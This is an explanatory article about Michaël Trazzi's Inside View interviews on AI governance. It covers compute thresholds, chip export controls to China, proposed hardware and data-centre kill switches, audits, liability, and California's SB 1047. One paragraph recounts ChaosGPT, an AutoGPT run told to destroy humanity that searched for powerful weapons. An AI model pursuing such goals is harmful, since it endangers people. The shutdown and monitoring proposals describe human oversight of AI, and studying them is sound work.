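# Michaël Trazzi's Inside View interviews on AI governance and compute policy

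## What are these interviews, and how does Trazzi question his guests?

The Inside View is a podcast in which Michaël Trazzi interviews researchers, engineers and campaigners about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that it will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most episodes cover technical research, but some cover governance, meaning the laws, company rules and international agreements that people might use to control how AI develops. The three main governance interviews, with Markus Anderljung, Shahar Avin and Siméon Campos, all date from 2022. Trazzi's conversations with Katja Grace and Holly Elmore about slowing AI down are also relevant to governance.

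### The name and the purpose

The name "Inside View" comes from forecasting. On the podcast's website, Trazzi reproduces a definition he found through Google. A forecaster who takes the inside view predicts from the details of the problem at hand, while one who takes the outside view, also known as reference class forecasting, predicts from how similar past cases turned out. For example, an engineer using the inside view to estimate how long a new railway will take to build adds up the months for surveys, tunnels and track. A colleague using the outside view looks up the last thirty railways, finds that most opened years late, and adjusts the estimate accordingly.

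The colleague's method is probably better for railways, because there are plenty of railways to compare. It is much harder to say which cases are comparable to a machine that could do most intellectual work. Comparisons with the steam engine, nuclear weapons and the internet would each lead to a different forecast. Trazzi's guests therefore argue largely from how they think the technology, companies and governments work. He wants people on the podcast to "discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI".

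Trazzi also uses the interviews to get people who disagree to talk. One guest, Breandan Considine, a doctoral student in computer science at McGill University, is far more optimistic about AI than most safety researchers. In the show notes to *The Inside View*, Trazzi explains that he sometimes invites such guests so that people in the AI community talk to each other more and coordinate better. He is not a neutral host. He adds in the notes that he disagrees with many of Considine's assumptions, and he later joined protests against AI companies.

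The governance guests mostly shared Trazzi's premises. Anderljung, Avin and Campos were all working on the dangers of advanced AI when he invited them, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different premises would be.

### The guests and the dates

Anderljung was Head of AI Policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then in Oxford. He had earlier been seconded to the Cabinet Office, where he advised on the UK's approach to regulating AI. Shortly before the interview, Anderljung argued in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (2022) that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years. He is now GovAI's Director of Policy and Research, according to its *Markus Anderljung* page. He has also served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of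 Practice for general-purpose AI.

Avin, a former Google engineer, was a senior researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. He spent most of his time on role-playing workshops in which participants act as governments and technology companies while AI advances. When CSER announced the episode, it listed the lessons of those workshops first among the topics. The following summer, in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, Avin (2023) presented a new paper on regulating the most advanced AI systems, which he co-wrote, though not as a lead author. Anderljung was also an author, so two of Trazzi's three main governance guests were soon making a joint case.

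Campos came from a different side of the field. He had helped found EffiSciences, a French non-profit that has trained hundreds of students in AI safety, according to Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos* profile. He also founded SaferAI, which works on auditing and risk management for general-purpose AI, and has since helped write technical standards. By the time his episode came out, he had started a newsletter, *Navigating AI Risk*, whose first post was about slowing AI down.

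Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project known for its surveys of what AI researchers expect from their field. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, organises protests and was running the Pause AI movement in the US when Trazzi interviewed her.

The Anderljung, Grace and Avin episodes came out in that order between early August and early November 2022. Trazzi recorded the Campos interview in October 2022 but did not release it until 29 April 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between, on 30 November 2022. The delay left parts of the conversation dated, as Trazzi warned listeners in the notes. Campos discusses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and ACT-1, an early system for operating software on a user's behalf, whereas a guest in spring 2023 would have discussed newer systems such as AutoGPT.

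The delay helps later readers because none of the three main guests had seen how the public and politicians would react to ChatGPT, so readers can check their forecasts of what governments would do. Elmore's interview came after that reaction. The version now in the feed dates from 22 January 2024 and replaces an upload with faulty audio. By then she had organised two protests, one of them ahead of the UK's AI summit.

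### Four terms

Listeners need some technical vocabulary to follow these conversations. A model such as GPT-3 consists of a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*, and *training* is the process of setting them. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times across a huge body of text.

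*Compute* is the computing power, in practice specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of one. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Anderljung and his co-authors attribute recent progress in AI largely to increases in the number of operations used in training, according to the summary of a later paper that GovAI lists among his publications.

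*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People in the field disagree about exactly where the line falls, and one of Trazzi's guests, the neuroscientist Blake Richards, thinks the concept is incoherent. In May 2023 Trazzi recorded a short explainer on the researcher Richard Ngo's attempt to make the concept more precise. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI, for example, beats most experts who get one minute per task. The definition replaces a yes-or-no threshold with a scale, though someone still has to decide which tasks count.

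A person's *timelines* are their estimate of how many years remain until AGI. In a July 2023 episode, Curtis Huebner, head of alignment at the research collective EleutherAI, estimated four to five years. Such estimates matter to policy because someone who expects AGI in five years has little use for a treaty that would take fifteen to negotiate.

### How Trazzi asks

Trazzi mixes open conversation with rounds of questions that need short, definite answers. The Anderljung episode begins with about six minutes of agreeing or disagreeing with other people's opinions, followed by some 25 minutes of questions from Twitter, before turning to GovAI's work. Avin's interview ends with Twitter questions. In an early episode on brain-computer interfaces, most of the questions already came from Trazzi's Twitter followers or from an online group he had helped set up. Audience questions bring up matters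 that host and guest might both overlook, but they tend to come from people who already follow Trazzi, which limits how far they widen the conversation.

He also asks for numbers. The Campos interview has chapters on putting numbers on confidence, betting on the arrival of AGI, and the probability of longer timelines. The Grace interview has one on a 7% chance that AI destroys the world. Numbers are useful because two people can both call a catastrophe "likely" when one means 20% and the other means 90%. But you can't tell from a number how the person arrived at it, and nobody has a track record of predicting this kind of catastrophe.

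Bets go further, since both parties must agree in advance on a definition of AGI and a deadline. A pessimist who wins a bet on catastrophe cannot collect, so some bettors have the optimist pay at once and the pessimist repay a larger sum later if the world is still there.

Trazzi also discussed a question about AI's limits with Grace and with the Montreal professor Irina Rish, which was what the least impressive thing is that AI will *not* be able to do within a few years (two in Grace's case, five in Rish's). This is harder than it looks because a sceptic can't give a safe answer, such as that AI will not run a country in two years. The answer must lie just beyond what the sceptic thinks AI can do, so a mistake shows up quickly.

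Trazzi is more combative with people who doubt that AI is dangerous. At conferences and universities, he has invited passers-by to change his mind about claims such as that the existential risk from AI is greater than 10%. In February 2024 he recorded a conversation with a friend, the engineer Emil Wallner, about OpenAI's video generator Sora and then, in the words of his notes, "proceeded to confront him about AI risk". Partway through they swapped roles, and a later chapter covers what Trazzi would do as head of OpenAI.

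### A worked example: Jack Clark's list

The opinions in Anderljung's agree-or-disagree round came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier led policy work at OpenAI. On 6 August 2022, Clark promised his Twitter followers one "spicy take" about AI policy for every like, and he posted about eighty. Readers shared the list, and *Spicy takes about AI policy (Clark, 2022)*, a post of favourite excerpts, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. The six-minute round had room for only a handful of the takes. Four of Clark's takes touch on subjects that Anderljung also discussed in the interview.

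In the first, Clark (2022) saw the real danger in Western AI policy as governments being "so unfathomably behind the frontier" that they had no idea how to regulate it, and perhaps could not, rather than harm from AI as such. In the second, he thought that problems such as bias get discussed because people can measure and audit them, while many long-term problems go undiscussed because nobody knows what to do about them. In the third, he observed that independent auditors of AI would be hard to establish because a government would have to arrange the funding, and most of the people able to run a private auditor would not do it full time or thought their time better spent at AI companies. In the fourth, he said that many developers of advanced AI feel they are in a race, that half of them desperately want to stop it, and that some privately just want to win.

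Clark was a well-placed insider, but he wrote these impressions quickly and for effect, and gave little evidence for them. Most of them also contain more than one claim, which makes them awkward to use in a yes-or-no round. A guest could agree that governments were far behind in 2022 but reject the suggestion that they might be unable to catch up. Anderljung's work seems to assume roughly this. Five days before Clark's thread, he had announced a team whose work was meant mainly for AI companies and the American, British and EU governments, which would make little sense if governments could not learn.

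Trazzi's selection of quotations from the interview, *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, gives Anderljung's views on the subjects in Clark's list, though it does not match his remarks to individual items. Anderljung says most about the split between present and long-term problems. He advises people who want to influence AI companies to find a problem that the company has now, or will soon have, and to solve it in a way that also prepares the company and the world for more advanced systems. His reason is partly political, since more people inside and outside the company will help with a problem they can already see. He points out that beliefs about human-level AI differ widely, and that a proposal that is useful only if very powerful systems arrive within twenty years or so will be difficult to push through. He wants policies that are "robust to worldviews".

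Clark describes a field in which some problems are measurable and others are baffling. Anderljung looks for the overlap between the two, which is sensible where an overlap exists. When a company lets outsiders test a hiring tool for bias, for example, the company develops procedures and the outsiders develop skills that may later be useful for testing something dangerous. But the most important rule may be one that matters only for systems nobody has built yet, and such a rule lacks the support of people concerned with present problems.

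Anderljung asks how outsiders could audit the most powerful models without the developer having to hand them to many different parties, which a company like Facebook would refuse to do. He also says a developer may cut back on safety to get there first because it believes its rival would use the technology badly, a motive for racing that Clark leaves out.

### What record there is

Trazzi published a full transcript and a list of timestamped chapters for each of the five conversations. For Anderljung and Avin, he also posted selected quotations on the Effective Altruism Forum, grouped under headings he wrote himself. These headings can overstate what the guest said. One in *Shahar Avin on How to Strategically Regulate Advanced AI* reads "The Most Cutting Edge AI Research Is Probably Private", but in the passage below it Avin said only that he did not know how much of it was public and "would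 not be confident that it is". Chapter titles are even weaker evidence of a guest's views, because no quotation accompanies them. They show that a subject came up, but any argument they suggest may be Trazzi's rather than the guest's.

The gap is smaller for Anderljung's idea about compute. Trazzi's heading for it is "With Great Compute Comes Great Responsibility", which he reused as a chapter title in the Rish episode. Anderljung offered the idea as something to explore, though the heading makes it sound like a settled principle. He said there could "maybe" be levels, with more responsibility attached to more compute. But he also called the idea "really promising" and said there were a number of ways to try to bring it about, with many details still to think through.

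## Why did the guests want to regulate computing power, and has it worked?

Avin, Anderljung and Campos all saw compute as one of the more promising places to apply rules to AI. This approach, called *compute governance*, covers tracking large amounts of compute, restricting who can get it and attaching duties to its use. Since the interviews, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have adopted thresholds based on training compute, much as Anderljung had suggested. The US government has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though it loosened some restrictions in 2025. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

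### Counting chips

Avin starts by comparing compute with data. Copying a folder of training data is "basically free", but another GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which developers train most models) has to be manufactured. Compute is also easy to measure, and a regulator who can count a company's chips can estimate what the company can train.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they can perform at most 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so the regulator can be confident that the company has not trained anything larger in that time. Nobody can do a similar calculation for data, because a gigabyte of Wikipedia is more useful to a developer than a gigabyte of forum posts, and there is no agreed measure of how much more.

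Lennart Heim, then a researcher at GovAI, gave a fuller version of the argument to Wiblin and Harris (2023) in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He distinguished the lasting properties of chips from the small number of companies able to make the best ones, which could change. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Heim estimated that TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture about 90% of the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs many of those chips but makes none. A government that wants to control the supply therefore needs the cooperation of a handful of companies, nearly all of them in the US, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands.

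Regulation of computing power can mostly exclude ordinary computers. Heim estimated that the specialised AI chips in data centres were probably less than 1% of all chips, and thought fewer than ten data centres in the world could train a leading model in 2023. He worked with Anderljung, so his agreement with him isn't independent support, but the facts about the industry are easy to check.

Campos relied on the same concentration. In December 2022, two months after Trazzi interviewed him, he estimated in *AGI timelines in governance* (Campos, 2022) that if AGI arrived before 2030, there was a 60% chance compute would still be centralised at that point. He reasoned that chip factories and their machines are so expensive that few companies can enter the business. After 2030 he expected more suppliers, partly because China was trying to build its own supply chain. He concluded that compute governance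 was more feasible if AGI came early.

### From responsibility to a threshold

To turn Anderljung's levels of responsibility into a rule, lawmakers need a compute threshold. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule of thumb can be used to estimate which models a given threshold would cover. The figures below use the parameter and token counts that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta published. For DeepSeek-V3, they count only the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token, out of 671 billion in total.

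| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The lower number, 10²⁵, comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Above it, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to assess and reduce that risk unless it can show the presumption is wrong. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also use a lower threshold. They generally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ operations, which GPT-3's training slightly exceeded.

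California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The US federal government set a threshold first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it fifteen months later, on his first day back in office.

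So Anderljung's idea has done well as a way of writing laws. It is harder to say whether thresholds pick out the right models.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in three and a half years, and a fixed threshold will no longer cover it. Heim raised the extreme case of an algorithm that let anybody train GPT-4 on a smartphone, and said he would struggle to govern such systems at all. Wiblin and Harris suggest in their introduction that ordinary computers might be able to train dangerous models within a decade or two, after which tracking compute would be impractical and invasive.

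Heim replied that the companies with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too. The compute used to train leading models had been doubling about every six months, faster than algorithms were improving, so the most capable systems would still come from a few large, visible data centres. Governments and big companies would have those systems first and could use them to prepare for the weaker ones everyone else would have later. He claimed only that compute governance would provide some extra years to prepare.

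This is a good answer if the worry is what the leading companies will build next. It is weaker if a fixed level of ability is dangerous, such as knowing enough to help someone make a biological weapon, because developing that ability will get cheaper every year however far ahead the leaders are.

The last two models in the table show how quickly a threshold can go wrong. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that V3 did better on most of its benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. Yet the EU's presumption covers Meta's model but not DeepSeek's. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. But officials would first have to notice the problem, and the threshold was meant to spare them from examining every model.

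Developers have also moved some of the work out of the initial training run. Since late 2024, they have got large improvements from further training on problems with checkable answers and from letting a model work longer on each question. California counts the further training towards its threshold, but not the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, although that also affects what the model can do.

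### Should the rules follow the company?

Dean Ball, who spent five months in the White House in 2025 and was the main staff writer of the US AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that regulation in general "invites path dependency" and that his big concern was getting locked into a poor arrangement. Agencies hire people to enforce a rule and companies organise their work around it, so it tends to survive after the reasons for it have gone, as could easily happen with a computing threshold chosen in 2023.

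In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed attaching duties to companies instead, based on something like their annual spending on AI research and development. They argued that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves in general, including how well it protects its models from theft and what it does with systems it hasn't released. Such a rule wouldn't need a new threshold every time someone found a better training method.

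Company-based rules can miss a newcomer. California's revenue test, for example, would exempt a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing, as was the case with Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. A test based on spending would probably cover it. Compute thresholds have the advantage that a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, and so knows whether the rules will apply.

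California's law uses both compute and revenue, but a developer's revenue matters only once it has crossed the compute threshold. The law also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year. That seems a reasonable answer to Ball's worry that the numbers will become outdated, though the agency can only recommend changes and only the legislature can make them.

### Building controls into the hardware

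Counting chips and setting thresholds do not physically stop anyone from training a model. Campos suggested also encouraging suppliers to put safety mechanisms on the chips. A reader of his post objected that this would take too long if AGI arrived before 2030. Engineers would have to develop the mechanisms, governments would have to adopt them, and the new chips would then need several more years to make up most of the world's compute. Campos agreed about the hardware, but pointed out that governments could monitor big training runs without changing any chips.

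The reader was right about the pace. In May 2025 the US Senate was only beginning to consider a bill that would require exported AI chips to be able to report their location, a much simpler function than judging whether a training run is safe.

Heim suggested a quicker way to monitor computing power. Most AI companies either own large cloud data centres or rent space in them, so a government could ask the owners to register anyone with more than about 5,000 chips. The owners generally can't see what their customers are computing, and customers such as Netflix, which rents from its competitor Amazon, depend on that secrecy. But the owners know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it, and that is enough to estimate the size of a training run.

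A cloud company can also cut off a customer immediately, which makes the data centre the easiest place for a shutdown switch. Heim said he might want a "big red off switch" there, although owners compete on keeping their machines running. A switch inside the chip would work even after the chip had been sold and shipped abroad. Heim, Anderljung, Avin and other researchers discussed this idea in a 2024 report, which HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* summarised. Regulators could disable chips remotely, and a chip might disable itself if tampered with. The researchers listed this among several options and warned that some might be infeasible or have drawbacks.

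The main drawback of a kill switch is security. When discussing complex AI systems, Avin had told Trazzi that engineers can prove software secure and still see it fail because they "made some bad assumptions about the hardware". A switch could fail in the same way, and anyone who broke into it could turn off hospitals' and banks' computers along with the dangerous ones. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected kill switches in chips for this reason in August 2025, calling them a gift to hackers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reject them, because Chinese officials had just summoned the company to ask whether its chips contained any.

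A switch in a data centre avoids much of this, since staff can operate it on site, but someone has to know where the data centre is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore starts by proposing that manufacturers and distributors give authorities records of past and future shipments, so that the authorities can find the hardware if they need to inspect it or shut it down. This needs no new technology, and each year of delay adds more chips to trace.

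### The chip controls on China

The most forceful use of compute governance began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. It also restricted the machines, software and parts China would need to make such chips itself. This was almost two months before ChatGPT's release, and the hosts of CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* noted that few people outside the AI companies then believed that adding compute would reliably produce better models.

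Campos thought the controls might make it much harder for China to catch up, but he also expected them to make China "try harder than ever" to build its own supply chain. He put the chance of Chinese companies matching Western ones by 2035 at about 35%. Heim was more confident about the restrictions on manufacturing equipment than about those on chips, though on balance he favoured both. He expected the chip restrictions to have more effect over time, because a developer stuck with old chips needs twice as many to keep up once its rivals' chips are twice as good, and 16 times as many after four doublings. The rivals are also building bigger clusters.

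That reasoning assumes the old chips really are old. The analyst Dylan Patel explained to ChinaTalk that the 2022 rules limited both a chip's performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, and a company could get round them by lowering just one of the two. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The US closed this gap in October 2023. Many people took DeepSeek's V3 model as proof that the controls had failed, but DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which the 2022 rules had allowed.

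Policy then became erratic. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It reversed that decision in July, and CSIS's *H20 Export Dispute and Industry Responses to the EU AI Code* describes the political opposition that followed. By September, Beijing was reportedly telling Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, which CSIS's *Is China Done with Nvidia’s AI Chips?* discusses. In December the White House agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, as CSIS's *White House Greenlights H200 Exports, DOE Unveils Genesis Mission* reports. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the performance measure in the US government's rules. The Commerce Department put the change into its regulations in January 2026.

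Officials had created the controls without a new law, which fits Campos's view that persuading a few people in each government can be enough. But it also meant the next administration could undo them without Congress.

The government has since applied export rules to a model as well. According to ChinaTalk, one order made it illegal for any foreigner to use a particular Anthropic model, even inside the US. Anthropic couldn't easily check every user's nationality, and some of its employees were presumably foreign, so use of the model stopped. Avin's point about copying still holds for a model whose files have leaked, but a model that stays on its developer's computers is easier to control because the government can send the company an order.

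Whether the controls have worked depends on whether one looks at chips or models. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, expected China to match Nvidia's H100 only in late 2027, about five years after Nvidia released it. In models, the gap is only months. Chinese developers have made up part of the difference with efficient algorithms, and they have also bought permitted chips and rented others abroad. They might be level or ahead without the controls, but nobody can test this. The H200 sales won't settle the question soon either, because installing new chips and training a model on them takes one to two years.

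Campos's 60% looks a little low so far, though the forecast can't be scored unless AGI arrives before 2030. In March 2026 Patel argued that ASML's machines would be the main limit on the world's supply of compute by 2030, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026). If he is right, manufacturing will still depend on one Dutch company. CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses December 2025 reports of a Chinese prototype of such a machine, which had not produced a working chip at the time. Chip design is less concentrated, with Google, Amazon and Huawei all developing alternatives to Nvidia's products.

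## What checks on developers did the guests want, and when?

Avin wanted AI companies to pay for the harm their systems cause and to show that powerful systems are safe before selling them. Anderljung was looking for ways to let outsiders examine the most powerful models, and Campos went on to work on audits and the standards behind them. The guests differed more over timing, mainly because Campos was planning for the possibility of AGI before 2030. Since the interviews, three US states have passed safety laws for developers of the most advanced models, and the Illinois law requires outside audits. None of these laws makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

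### Fines and red tape

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Avin proposed "misalignment fines" for companies whose systems harm others, to give those companies a financial reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on extra testing that would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth doing because it prevents an average of $100 million in damage, but a developer that never pays for accidents gains nothing from it. A fine equal to the damage fixes this if the company can pay. But a company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so it does better to skip the testing, which would save it only $20 million on average. Fines therefore work worst for the largest disasters, and nobody could collect them after human extinction.

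Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Trazzi later filmed, favoured strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, and punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. Companies can afford to pay for small accidents, so heavier payments after such accidents could restore some of the incentive to be careful. This helps only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent catastrophes.

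A court also has to decide who caused the harm. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Anderljung described ChaosGPT, an experiment in which somebody told AutoGPT to destroy humanity. The program searched for the most powerful weapons and kept returning to the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The program did no damage, but if it had, a court would have had to divide the blame among the user, AutoGPT's developer and OpenAI, whose model AutoGPT ran on.

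Avin's other proposal, "alignment red tape", would apply before a sale. The more powerful the system, the more a developer would have to spend on proving it safe, secure and aligned before it could make a profit. He modelled this on medicine, where start-ups accept constant inspections because they would otherwise face fines or jail. A delayed launch costs a company money whether or not an accident ever happens, so even one too small to pay for a disaster has a reason to collect evidence of safety early.

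The comparison with medicine is imperfect because general-purpose models are harder to test. The maker of a medical device tests it for a stated use, and inspectors can count the patients it helped and harmed. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and nobody has a test that can prove it will behave well in situations the testers didn't think of. In practice, "proving" would have to mean passing the best tests available. Rules that apply at the point of sale also don't cover models that a company uses internally, and Avin himself suspected that companies were holding back some of their results. He also thought Europe's heavy regulation helped explain why it had no very large technology companies, although he worried more about the US.

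### Letting outsiders check

Someone has to judge whether a system has passed. Anderljung expected companies to refuse to hand their models to many outsiders, so he wanted "incentive-compatible" arrangements that would give a company reason to cooperate. For instance, an auditor could question a model that stays on the developer's computers, or work in the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. The drawback is that the developer has a lot of control over what the auditor sees.

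In his December 2022 post, Campos wrote that setting standards and building an audit system without loopholes would take so long that such methods would probably do more good after 2030, though he wasn't confident. He still made them his work at SaferAI. According to Foresight Institute, he has also worked on risk management standards, particularly for language models, at the international bodies ISO and IEC and their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC. He did this work after Trazzi interviewed him, so the interview doesn't cover what he learned from it.

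Without a standard, an auditor can only check whether the company kept its own promises, and a company that promises little will pass easily. A risk management standard typically has a company list the ways its system could do serious harm, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, and reduce any risk above a limit. The company should set the limit first, because it will be tempted to change it after seeing the results. The estimates are the hard part, because aircraft engineers have decades of failure rates to work from, but nobody has similar data for an AI system that helps a terrorist or escapes its developer's control.

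If a company follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised under the AI Act, regulators presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the first of these standards in 2025 but missed the deadline, much as Campos would have predicted.

### Early or late?

Avin explained the timing problem with the *Collingridge dilemma*, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, lawmakers know too little about it to write good rules. By the time they know enough, people have built so much around the technology that it is hard to change.

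Avin thought governments could make the dilemma easier by passing rules early and designing them to be updated. In 2022 governments cared about AI mostly because of bias and privacy. He was content to start there, as long as the rules covered more than privacy by the time the world had "giant drone swarms and highly manipulative chatbots". He also wanted people who took the larger risks seriously to be in positions of power before the time came to act. But the changes to the chip controls showed that rules that are easy to update can also be easily weakened.

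He didn't think governments could wait for certainty. He told Trazzi that "if you want to regulate an explosion", you have to do it before it happens. Once AI is transforming the world month by month, or even week by week, normal law-making is too slow. He allowed one exception, for regulators who have very powerful AI to help them keep up, though they would then depend on the kind of system they were trying to control.

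Anderljung advises starting with present harms and choosing policies that people with different views of the future can support. This advice fits the first part of Avin's plan, but it fits less well with the explosion, because Avin argues that governments need a rule for that before most people are convinced it is coming.

Campos thought the right plan depended on the date. He wrote his post partly in reply to Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, who had argued that the best actions were mostly the same whatever one's timelines. Some things looked easier to Campos if AGI came soon. Fewer than 15 companies would be in a position to build it, against perhaps more than 50 by 2030, and the supply of chips would probably still be concentrated. New laws were another matter. These are some of the probabilities that Campos gave:

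| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| If AGI arrives before 2030, an organisation already trying to build it will succeed first | 85% |
| If AGI arrives before 2030, national policy won't have had strong positive effects | 70% |
| Work on companies' internal governance is more promising if AGI arrives before 2030 | 75% |
| Avoiding publicity about AGI risk is more promising if AGI arrives before 2030 | 60% |
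| Coordinating with national governments is more promising if AGI arrives after 2030 | 65% |

The 75% is how sure Campos was that work inside companies matters more if AGI comes early, not the chance that such work will succeed. He also set a high bar for "strong" effects, giving the example of a government forcing companies to keep their best models on isolated computers during training.

He gave the 70% figure because politicians act when voters care, and he thought it would probably take more than seven years to shift American opinion far enough. Yet he leaned towards keeping AGI risk out of the public eye if AGI was coming soon, because explaining its danger also means explaining its power, which might tempt governments to build it themselves. If the people most worried about AI keep quiet, voters are less likely to care, and governments are more likely to do little, as he forecast.

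Avin's red tape requires a strong law before AI starts transforming the world. If Campos was right about both AGI and governments, that law would come too late, and the effort would be better spent persuading a few companies. But if AGI takes until 2040, Campos's plan gives up years when governments could have been learning to regulate.

A reader of the post objected that nobody should plan around a single date. The reader argued that moving a median estimate by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points, so it shouldn't change the plan much. Campos agreed that large funders should prepare for a range of dates, but thought this too demanding for one person or a small organisation. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* similarly suggests dividing the work, with people at AI companies and in key government jobs concentrating on very short timelines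 and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the odds.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) weights each scenario by multiplying its probability by the good that a given effort would do if it came true. Someone who puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at 30% should still prepare for that case first if their work would do three times as much good in it, since 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. Campos's percentages rank strategies but don't measure how much more good one would do than another, so they can't settle the choice alone.

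### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, came close to Avin's combination of fines and red tape. It would have required developers of powerful models to test them for safety before release, according to The Hill. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* adds that outside auditors would have checked the companies' published safety protocols. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down models they directly controlled. After an amendment in June, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

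Opponents of the bill included the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Fortune (2024) reported opponents' complaints that the wording was vague and that developers might be liable for how customers used or modified a model. They wanted rules on the uses of AI instead. They also thought the bill would favour rich companies over start-ups and help China take the lead.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in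 a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Trazzi made a documentary about the bill. By late October he had recorded 23 interviews. The supporters he interviewed included Wiener, all the co-sponsors and Elmore, and the ten opponents included Dean Ball. Three others had started as critics and moved towards the middle, or supported the bill with reservations. One of them, the economist Samuel Hammond, first attacked the bill as too aggressive and later thought it worth passing even though amendments had left it "toothless".

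Trazzi (2024) asked for money to finish his film in *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, where he quoted remarks from the debate without saying who made them. One was that "regulation shouldn't be written in blood", meaning that lawmakers shouldn't wait for a disaster. Another was that "almost no human creation worth its salt was made from pure thought", which sounds like a case for gaining experience with a technology first. Together, the two remarks come close to restating the Collingridge dilemma.

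Trazzi later wrote in *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* that claims that the bill required kill switches on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were false even before amendments made this explicit. But he agreed with critics that the extra liability would have discouraged Meta from releasing such models, and he met many start-up founders who were sincerely worried about it. He also traced talking points from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz through Li to members of Congress, and noted that the firm was a lead investor in Li's start-up. This connection is a reason to check Li's arguments carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

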